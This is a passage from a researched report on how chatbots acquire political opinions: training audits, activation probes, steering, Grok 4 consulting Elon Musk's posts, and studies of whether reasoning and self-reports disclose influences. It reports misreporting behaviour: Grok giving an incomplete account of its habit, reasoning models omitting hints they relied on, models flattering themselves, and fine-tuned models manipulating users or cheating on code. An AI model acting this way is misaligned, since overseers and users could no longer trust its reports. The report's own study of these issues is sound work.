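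The main tests used one-word answers, and preferring "freedom" to "love" is very different from having an opinion on the top rate of income tax. The controlled runs also started from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so they show the influence of the starting model, not of pretraining alone. The evidence for pretraining's influence comes from the base models, which show similar differences.

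### Where the studies disagree

Christian and colleagues argue that preference training can't easily override the values a model acquires in pretraining, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values. They disagree partly because their studies were designed differently. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left out pretraining and tracked a chatbot's full answers, whereas Christian and colleagues used reward models to rank single words. A model's tendency to take sides or stay neutral may be easy to change with a few thousand examples, even if subtler associations from pretraining persist.

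The evidence on politics also conflicts. Earlier work that Fulay and colleagues set out to explain reported that base models move left after fine-tuning. But the stances of OLMo 3 correlated strongly with its training data both before and after post-training, and those datasets all leaned left. Neither result separates the effect of the base model from that of post-training. To do that, researchers would have to combine several base models with several post-training datasets and measure how much of the difference in political stance comes from each. *Value Drifts* contains a small experiment of this kind. On immigration, Llama and Qwen both became more neutral after fine-tuning on WildChat and more supportive after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which suggests that fine-tuning explains the stance on that topic.

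Evidence from a commercial developer also points to supervised fine-tuning, though it doesn't cover political opinions. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to the base models behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In tests of refusals, cheating on programming tasks and choices in ethical dilemmas, the resulting models behaved much like the finished products. The team warns against assuming the same of other companies' models.

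This is consistent with OpenAI's goblins, which apparently began with reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning data often contains answers from older models. A habit that one model learned from a reward can therefore reach the next through supervised fine-tuning. WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's reluctance to take sides in the same way. An audit that covered only the new model's training would correctly identify the fine-tuning stage but miss the original cause.

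In a later experiment, Google DeepMind isolated the effect of these borrowed answers by replacing them and retraining, which the goblin investigation did not do. The team trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. One version was trained on the answers already in that data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and another on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the version trained on Gemini's answers often produced responses doubting that the year was really 2026. Since the base model and prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the answers.

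The researchers narrowed the cause down to 734 prompts for which one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced the confusion, and replacing only those answers removed it. But when the team deleted the prompts instead of replacing the answers, the confusion remained. Gemini's other answers were apparently enough to teach it, though the team doesn't know which of their features were responsible. If political opinions behave the same way, a developer could delete every fine-tuning example about taxes, see no change in the chatbot's stance, and wrongly conclude that fine-tuning wasn't the cause.

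## Finding the opinion inside the network

Auditing a training run takes checkpoints, reward scores and fine-tuning data, which a developer may not have kept. The developer can also examine the finished weights. While a model answers a question about taxing the wealthy, every layer produces activations, which in Llama 3.1 8B are 4,096 numbers per token. If the model tends to argue for the tax, something in those numbers must make "rise" more likely than "fall".

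Someone who finds a political pattern in the activations could be claiming any of three things:

- The activations contain information about politics that a classifier can read.
- That information affects what the model writes.
- The information came from particular training data.

A classifier is enough to show that the network contains the information, and altering the activations can show that the information affects the text. But tools that examine only the finished network can't show where the information came from, because the weights contain no record of which documents shaped them. Finding the source still requires a retraining experiment.

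### Reading politics with a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. The usual kind is linear. It consists of a list w with one number for each activation, and it scores a text with activations a by multiplying the two lists together:

score = a · w = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Suppose a layer had only two activations and training had set w to (2, −1), with positive scores meaning Republican. A text with activations (3, 1) would score 5 and count as Republican, while a text with activations (1, 4) would score −2 and count as Democratic. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far a text's activations lie along it.

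In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three open chat models, each with about 7 billion weights, to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. They recorded the activations of each model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They then trained a separate probe on each head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

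For politicians left out of the training, the ranking predicted from the best head in each model correlated with the true ranking at about 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes weren't just flexible enough to fit any set of scores. More complex, non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the politicians' scores, which are on the web. They applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had found something more general than memorised scores for politicians. The politicians and outlets were all American, but Nourji (2026) has since extended the method to the European Parliament.

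In all these experiments, the prompt names a politician for the model to imitate, so the probe measures how the model represents that politician's views, not the model's own stance. A model could represent Rand Paul's views accurately and still argue for higher taxes when the prompt doesn't mention him.

Probes can also find information that the network doesn't use. A probe could probably detect from the activations whether a question about taxes used British or American spelling, even if the answer would be the same either way.

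### Breaking the activations into features

A probe gives one score but doesn't show what went into it. A direction that separates Republican from Democratic texts might combine views on taxes, references to particular politicians and a fondness for capital letters. To separate such ingredients, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find out what raters like. Applied to activations, it approximates them as a sum:

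a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each z is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to the real activations as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once.

The features come without names, so researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. If the texts all complain about tax increases, the researchers might label the feature "opposition to taxes", but the feature may also respond weakly to other things.

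The sum also explains a probe's score, since multiplying both sides by w gives

a · w ≈ b · w + z₁(d₁ · w) + z₂(d₂ · w) + …

Each term is the contribution of one feature. A feature that is very active but nearly at right angles to w adds almost nothing.

### Altering the activations to test for cause

To find out whether a direction affects the answer, researchers change the activations while the model writes. Developers can use the same operation, steering, to control a model's answers, but here it serves as an experiment. With v as a direction of length 1, there are two common versions:

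- Amplification adds a multiple of the direction: a′ = a + αv.
- Ablation removes whatever lies along it: a′ = a − (a · v)v.

If a is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), amplifying with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablating gives (0, 4).

Amplifying a direction tests whether it can influence the text, while ablating it tests whether the model's ordinary answer depends on it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, for example if the network has several ways to produce the same opinion. A careful experiment also needs a control in which the researchers add a random direction of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will alter the text.

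Kim and colleagues added their probes' directions while the models wrote short statements on nine political issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of the statements, after a check had shown that its ratings agreed closely with those of people from both parties. When the researchers altered at least 64 attention heads, the strength of the intervention correlated with the slant of the text at 0.61 for Llama 2 and at about 0.4 for Mistral and Vicuna. The directions therefore had some causal effect, but it was much less predictable than the accuracy of the probes would suggest.

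Changes to the early and middle layers worked, while changes from the middle to the last layers had almost no effect. Yet the attention head that most accurately predicted ideology in Vicuna was in layer 24 of 32, so political views may be easiest to detect in layers where changing them has little effect.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

Two studies by the political scientist Wendy Tam apply all of these tools to one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave the post-trained version of the model 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and asked which party each author belonged to. The model was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then recorded the model's activations as it processed the tweets and trained a probe on each of its 32 layers to predict the author's party.

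The measure of accuracy was *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. The AUC was close to 0.5, the level of guessing, in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and changed little afterwards. Tam chose layer 18 for the interventions because the direction is stable there and enough layers remain for a change to affect the text.

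The paper's summary gives the probe's AUC at layer 18 as 0.945, while the follow-up study gives it as 0.935. The lower figure is the better estimate because it comes from cross-validation, in which each tweet is scored by a probe that wasn't trained on it. The higher figure comes from scoring the tweets with the finished probe, apparently including the tweets used to train it. Even 0.935 may be too high. Tam doesn't report keeping each politician's tweets together when dividing the data, so the probe could have gained accuracy by learning the style of particular politicians.

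The model's direct answers were much less accurate than the probe, although the two results use different measures. Tam reports the separation between the parties' scores. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width and each party has the same number of tweets, the best cut-off would classify about 83% of tweets correctly, still well above the 64.4% for direct answers. The activations contained information about who wrote the tweets that the model didn't fully use when asked for it.

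Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time. An earlier version, which penalised activity without fixing the number of active features, had failed, with more than 27,000 active on an average tweet. Five of the ten features that best separated the parties had recognisable political content. The 30 tweets that most activated one of these, feature 9036, all leaned Republican, but the feature's label was less certain. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes it as rhetoric against the administration on subjects such as the tax authority, immigration and energy, while the follow-up calls it "anti-Biden attack rhetoric". The label for feature 19268 also changed, from voting rights and democracy to progressive legislative advocacy.

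To test causation, Tam gave the model 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues and shifted its activations along the probe's direction by 15% to 30% of their length. After a push to the left, the completion of "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" described long-term benefits for workers, with a study from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute as support. After a push to the right, it described a cost of about $1,200 per family, with a study from the libertarian Cato Institute. Some outputs included quotations attributed to real politicians and commentators, usually ones who fitted the direction of the push. Tam could not find these quotations anywhere.

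Tam writes that the intervention "reliably flips stances", but the printed examples are less consistent. The answers to three of five political prompts changed as expected. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was pushed. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, it defended a law that would expand the court when pushed to the right, and produced a warning against expansion, attributed to Barack Obama, when pushed to the left. The paper gives no success rate for the 150 prompts and no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't print the unaltered answers, so readers can't easily see how far each push moved the text.

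Ablating the partisan direction worked unevenly. The text about Bernie Sanders became a neutral biography, but the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that the model may represent politics along several directions, that later layers may restore what the ablation removed, or that a general lean may be spread throughout the weights. In each case, the direction would be one influence on the text rather than the place where the model's opinion is stored.

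*The Amplifying Mirror* also concludes that the model adapts its answers to the party it infers for the user. This goes beyond the evidence, because the probe learned to predict the party of a tweet's author and the experiments never varied who was asking.

### The same direction before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared the post-trained model with its base model to see how post-training had affected this direction. Tam ran both models on 84 unfinished sentences about political, historical, scientific and everyday subjects, from abortion access to cooking steak, and used the probe from the earlier study to score their activations at layer 18.

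| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |
| Activity of the five policy features | Occasional | None |

The text changed too. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the highest-scoring prompt, in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the post-trained model described the organisation from outside and listed its positions. Even without the Heritage prompt, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, nearly three times that of the post-trained model. This check was needed because a range depends on only two prompts, so one outlier could have exaggerated the narrowing.

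It's less clear that what narrowed was partisanship. Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained model and acknowledges that its scores can't be read as partisan in the base model. On an average prompt, only 18 of the 64 active features were the same in both models, so the activations had changed a great deal. A probe trained on the base model might find a different direction, in which case each model's range would have to be measured along its own direction before the two were compared.

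The format of the prompts, which the paper doesn't describe, could also explain part of the narrowing. The post-trained model's answers read like replies in a chat, so Tam may have wrapped its prompts in the usual chat markers. If so, and if the activations came from the last token, that token would have been the same marker for all 84 prompts, whereas the base model's prompts ended in different words. This alone would make the post-trained model's activations more alike. It would also fit the drop in the number of active features, which wasn't confined to political prompts.

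The policy features were already rarely active in the base model, so their disappearance is a smaller change than it may seem. Feature 9036 responded to one prompt and feature 12677, labelled social justice advocacy, to six, including prompts about breakfast and buying a car. That makes 7 activations out of a possible 168. The autoencoder learned its features from tweets, and a short, unfinished sentence may not resemble a tweet enough to activate them.

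A probe's score may have little to do with the model's stance. The post-trained model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although Tam judged its answers to be balanced. Of that score, 0.114 came from the autoencoder's constant, 0.041 from the features and 0.013 from approximation error. A single feature, number 32143, accounted for 79% of the features' share. The 20 tweets that activated it most had numbered points, citations and formal language. Eighteen of them leaned Republican, but their subjects ranged from election reform to fentanyl, so the model scored as slightly Republican partly because it writes in orderly lists.

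Tam attributes the constant, 0.114, to the average position of congressional tweets on the partisan axis. But in the paper's own figures, Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, and the average of any mixture of the two must lie between those values. The largest part of the supposed Republican offset therefore remains unexplained.

### Did post-training cut the connection?

*The Neutral Mask* concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from influencing the text. The evidence comes from a second set of interventions, in which Tam added single features to the activations of the base and post-trained models while they completed 12 prompts. With feature 9036 added, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke". The post-trained model described what the programmes are designed to do, much as it had without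 the added feature.

This seems to contradict *The Amplifying Mirror*, in which altering the partisan direction changed the post-trained model's text dramatically. The main difference is what Tam added. The earlier study used the whole direction and the later one mostly used single features, which have far less effect on the partisan score:

| Added at the same strength (α = 6) | Change in partisan score |
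|---|---|
| The whole direction | +12.00 |
| Feature 9036, against Biden | +1.46 |
| Feature 19268, progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| Feature 32143, formal style | +0.44 |

These changes are identical in both models because they follow from the geometry of the added directions, so they don't show that both networks responded in the same way. *The Neutral Mask* included the whole direction as a control, but it prints no examples of the resulting text, which would be the most important comparison.

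The two findings are compatible if post-training made the text less sensitive to some political features without disconnecting the direction as a whole. Tam comes close to this view when calling the model's neutrality fragile and citing the earlier steering results as proof that the structure still works. "Severing" is then the wrong word, because adding the whole direction would have done nothing if the connection had been cut.

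A simpler difference between the studies may be whether the prompts included chat markers. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the earlier study, the post-trained model often continues a sentence as if it were a news article, sometimes with an invented byline. In *The Neutral Mask*, the same model responds to "Medicare for All would" like an assistant, by describing the proposal. The earlier study may have left out the chat markers, which could have made the model behave more like a base model from the start. Settling this would require giving both models the same prompts with and without chat markers, adding in turn the whole direction, single features and random directions of matching size, and having judges rate the text without knowing which condition produced it.

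So far, there is good evidence only that Llama 3.1 8B contains information about American party politics after post-training, and that a large enough change along that direction can alter what it writes, at least in some formats. Neither study shows that the direction produces the model's ordinary answers. Comparing the base and post-trained versions could in principle show what post-training as a whole changed, but not whether fine-tuning examples or preference data caused the change, or which pretraining documents the base model learned from.

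### More than one kind of left and right

Because a single left-right axis can hide differences between issues, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for four separate directions in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights:

| Dimension | Left-leaning end | Right-leaning end |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
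| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They took 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write statements about them from each end of the relevant dimension. Linear probes identified which end new statements came from with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model. Accuracy was lowest on the civil dimension in every model. Since GPT-4o wrote all the statements from lists of concepts such as "wealth redistribution" and "deregulation", the probes may have learned some of its stock phrases. But the probes were also highly accurate on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias survey, where a probe trained on a single left-right axis did worse.

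The directions for different concepts can overlap. On a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0, one of the methods found a similarity of 0.85 between economic equality, a left-leaning concept, and civil authority, a right-leaning one, in layer 8 of Llama 3 8B. By layer 28 the similarity had fallen to −0.17. A developer who used the layer 8 direction for economic equality to look for support for taxing the rich might also pick up support for censorship, and couldn't tell the two apart from the probe's score alone.

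Hu and colleagues also tested the tax question itself by giving Mistral 7B the statement "taxes should be increased on the rich to provide for the poor" and asking whether the social impact would be positive or negative. They followed the answer through the network with the *logit lens*, which turns a middle layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Without any change, the model leaned towards "positive". When they added a right-leaning direction, "negative" became the leading candidate, but "subject", the beginning of an answer such as "This is a subjective question", replaced it in the last two layers.

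This result shows that later layers can counteract a change made earlier. The researchers see it as a sign that a model's stated opinions can differ from its internal intentions, but they had put the negative judgement there themselves, so it doesn't show that Mistral had a hidden opinion about taxes. Counteraction by later layers could also help explain why Tam's single features moved the partisan score in the post-trained Llama without changing its text, though that was a different model.

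### How a system prompt changes the reading

The meaning of a probe's score can depend on the instructions the model has received, even though the probe's direction stays fixed. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They used more than 9,000 common words to compare the directions for pairs of concepts such as liberal–conservative and good–bad. With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), while words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" under the conservative persona (r = 0.79).

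This affected probes for truth and morality. The researchers trained the probes with no system prompt on uncontroversial examples, such as true and false statements about a film's genre, then applied them to disputed claims. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear truth probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no system prompt, 98% under the liberal persona, and below 50% under the conservative one. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts under both personas, with one partial exception, so a developer who checked a probe only on such facts would miss the problem.

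In such cases, the probe may be correctly measuring what a conservative character would accept as true. But a developer who wanted to know the model's own position on a tax would get a different reading for each character, so any claim about the model's position has to specify the system prompt.

Kozlowski and colleagues also come closer than the other studies to showing where the opinions come from. They trained two small word models, which learn only which words occur near each other. One was trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones, with about 69 million tokens for each. The differences between these two models correlated at 0.67 with the differences between Llama's two personas. Llama has evidently learned associations like those in partisan writing, but this correlation, like those between corpora and models, doesn't identify which documents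 Llama learned them from.

Kozlowski and colleagues also asked post-trained Llama open questions with no system prompt, and it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. This weakens Tam's claim that the same model is neutral whenever it can answer freely, and the related suggestion that forced choice may have produced the left-leaning results of earlier studies. Some of the questions were about matters of fact, such as climate change and fraud in the 2020 election, where agreeing with liberals may just mean being accurate. The model's answers to moral questions, on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership, are harder to explain that way. Tam's prompts were sentence openings, which invite description more than judgement, so both results could be right for the prompts they used.

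### Tracing the steps to one answer

Probes and single features don't show how a network gets from a question to an answer. *Attribution graphs* are meant to show this for one prompt at a time. Each point in the graph is a feature, a token of the prompt or a possible next token, and each link is an estimate of how much one point contributed to another. For the tax question, a graph might run from "wealthy" to a feature for inequality, then to one for redistribution, and then to "rise". Researchers can check a link by suppressing a feature in the real network and seeing whether later features weaken as predicted.

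Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) made the method available for popular open models and says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. The researchers who developed the method reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they presented were successes. Opinions are probably hard to trace this way because their causes may be spread over many weak features, most of which a readable graph has to leave out. Each graph also explains only one output, so it can't by itself explain a stance that a chatbot takes across many conversations.

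Anthropic has used the method on its own commercial models. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Claude picks a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it, and how it does arithmetic. It also says that developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of a political stance in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The political studies used open models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer, although Kozlowski and colleagues found similar effects of personas in models with up to 70 billion.

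## What the chatbot says about its own reasons

Most users and journalists can't inspect a model's activations, so they ask the chatbot why it holds a view. A chatbot that has just argued for taxing the wealthy will readily give a reason, such as research on inequality. It generates this explanation the same way it generated the answer, by producing a likely continuation of the text, without access to any record of its training. An explanation can be a likely continuation because it would sound plausible from anyone who gave that answer, whether or not it is true.

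*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT says it holds no political views when asked directly, but also lists several studies that measured a left lean in its answers.

A self-report can still be informative. The model can quote the system prompt, any search results and any reasoning it wrote before answering, because they are part of its input. Fine-tuning that changes a model's behavior may also change how it describes itself. The model can also use activations from earlier in the conversation as it writes its explanation, so the explanation could in principle reflect the computation behind the answer.

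### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. It is a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and users could read those steps. Within days, some of them noticed that it was looking up Musk's opinions.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported "in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and demanded a one-word answer. The reasoning began with a statement that Grok has no personal opinions. Before answering "Israel", the model searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts about the conflict, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

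In a test by data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer about the conflict concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*. TechCrunch also saw Grok search for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked innocuous questions, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*.

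Grok's searches for Musk's posts are solid evidence because the software actually ran them. Its stated reason for searching is generated text, like any other explanation it gives. It's also unclear whether the posts changed the answer, since Grok might have said "Israel" anyway. Asking the question many times with search on and off would help settle that.

An instruction from xAI would have been the simplest explanation. But when Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the text it returned instructed the model to find sources representing all sides of a controversy and didn't mention Musk. This is also a self-report, but a relatively reliable one because the prompt is part of the model's input. xAI published its prompts too, although Willison found that the published history omitted a line the company had blamed for earlier antisemitic posts. A hidden instruction still seems unlikely,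 but the published prompts can't rule it out.

The news agency AFP asked Grok whether it was programmed to consult Musk. Grok replied that doing so was "not a default or mandated step", according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. The reply was apparently accurate about Grok's instructions, and most of AFP's questions didn't lead Grok to mention Musk. But Grok's reasoning on other questions clearly showed a habit of consulting him, which someone relying on the reply would have missed.

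Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. He supported this with a test suggested by another user, changing "who do you support" to "who should one support". Grok then ran several searches and, despite the one-word limit, wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides.

This suggests that asking for Grok's own opinion triggered the search for Musk's. But Willison reported only one run of each wording, and results varied between runs. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". AFP also found that Grok looked up Musk's posts when asked "Should we colonize Mars?", although that question isn't about Grok's opinion. Musk is an obvious person to look up for a question about Mars, so that search may have had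 a different cause. A better test would run each wording 50 times and count the searches for Musk.

On 15 July, four days after Willison's post, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasons that it has no opinion as an AI, then searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". Willison's example is evidence of the search but not of this motive, since the model's reasoning mentions only Musk's influence. AFP's example fits the motive better, because when asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok noted that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". xAI could study the model directly, but it published no experiment, and its staff could have read Willison's explanation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

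xAI announced two remedies. It changed the system prompt, which by 15 July required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison also found a new line telling the model to avoid searching when a user asks about its identity or preferences. The second remedy was to be a change to the model itself. A note in the prompt said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

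There appears to be no public report that xAI delivered the second fix. Grok's extravagant praise of Musk that November doesn't show whether the company did, because The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found the praise only in the version on X, not in the private chatbot.

### Whether written reasoning names what changed the answer

Researchers can measure how often written reasoning discloses an influence by adding a known one to the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

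| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

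The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier Anthropic study found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% in Young's test. Young used more explicit hints, which may account for much of the difference.

The rates also depend on what counts as disclosure. A second method, which counted any recognisable mention of the hint, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) doesn't count a bare mention as disclosure either. This matters for political questions, where a model could note that a user is a union organiser and then argue for higher taxes as if the user's job had made no difference.

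Young's method may overcount omissions because it treats the hint as the cause whenever an answer changes to match it, even if the answer changed for another reason. The study also didn't measure how often the reasoning attributed an answer to a hint that had no effect.

In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to choose one option, so many answers may have been too short to include an explanation. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses most mentions of the hint.

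*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an omission doesn't necessarily make the reasoning false. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many steps. For example, a system prompt about helping working families might make the model more likely to consider arguments about inequality, which might then lead it to support a tax increase. The reasoning would record those arguments accurately but omit why the model considered them instead of arguments about investment. *Thought Branches* looks for such effects by restarting the reasoning many times from different sentences and checking how the final answers change.

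In all these experiments, the hint was in the input, where the model could quote it. If a model learned an opinion from its raters, there is no such text to quote, so its reasoning is probably less likely to reveal the cause.

### Describing a habit learned in training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models can describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, even when no training example describes those habits. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of that study's tests on open models. They fine-tuned one model to prefer gambles to smaller, guaranteed rewards, another to write insecure code, and a third to manipulate people into saying a secret word, then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

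The answers matched the habit 100% of the time for gambling, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words. The published results don't include how often the models gave such answers before fine-tuning. In the closest comparison, a model was steered with a direction learned from the wrong task, and 10% to 22% of answers still counted as describing the habit being tested.

These correct answers may not require the model to examine its behavior. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single direction to the model's activations. A direction that makes a model choose gambles could also make it answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. That answer would still help a developer who didn't know the model favored gambles. A model fine-tuned on essays supporting a wealth tax might likewise describe itself as egalitarian, but this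 wouldn't reveal which essays were responsible.

Researchers have also trained models to describe their own behaviour more accurately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many versions of one model, each fine-tuned to have a known habit. It then trains a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to make every version describe its own habit. A further round of training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested this approach on eight new fine-tuned models, including one with no hidden habit. The rate at which they reported a hidden habit ranged from 100% to zero. A model could therefore have a political lean even if it doesn't report one when using an adapter.

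Ordinary self-descriptions are much less accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected, and correlated those rates with the model's predictions.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
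|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe a typical AI assistant, probably because their training text contains many descriptions of one. Models also flattered themselves, predicting rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most advanced models showed no clear improvement, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small one.

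None of the nine evaluations measured political opinions. The closest political equivalent would be to ask a chatbot which topics it leans furthest on, then compare its prediction with its actual answers.

An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), reported a more encouraging result: models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the two results concern different kinds of prediction. While a model reads one prompt, its activations may already contain information about its likely response, but they don't contain a rate across many situations. A stance is a pattern across many answers, so it is more like such a rate. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. This improved some predictions but also changed the behavior, so the models were partly describing how they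 had behaved before the fine-tuning.

### Noticing a change in the activations

Researchers can test whether a model's reports can reflect its internal state by changing that state and asking the model about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added directions for concepts, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and they almost never reported one when nothing had been added. In the successful cases, the model reported the change before the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred the change from its own words.

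Models can notice a change to their internal state more easily than they can identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two open models, Qwen and Llama, often detected an injected concept but named the wrong one. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control runs, but there were only 30 runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

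Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a chatbot why it gave an answer. He inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's reply, and Claude later called it an accident. When he also added a direction for bread to Claude's activations before the word, Claude accepted it as intentional. Claude's explanation depended on its activations but was wrong about where the word came from.

A political lean would probably be harder for the chatbot to detect than an injected concept, because the injection is a sudden disturbance, while a lean learned in training is present whenever the subject comes up.

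### Checking a self-report

A chatbot's explanation of its opinion is most useful when it names something a tester can remove, such as an instruction or a web page. If the chatbot attributes the opinion to its raters, only the developer can check, by auditing the training run. If it says the opinion came from economics papers, checking would require a retraining experiment, and the chatbot may only be repeating what people commonly write about language models.

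Before any of this, the tester can ask the same question in new conversations, put it to other chatbots, and ask why AI assistants in general hold the view. If the explanations are the same, they provide little evidence about this model. The wording should be neutral, since "Did your raters make you left-wing?" is a leading question.

A chatbot's denial that something influenced its answer deserves less weight than an admission, because models tend to describe themselves favourably and often leave out influences that changed their answers. An admission also needs checking, since nobody knows how often models name an influence that had no effect. Grok's searches for Musk's posts were better evidence than either, because other people could repeat the question and see whether it searched for them again.

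## Changing the answers without changing the weights

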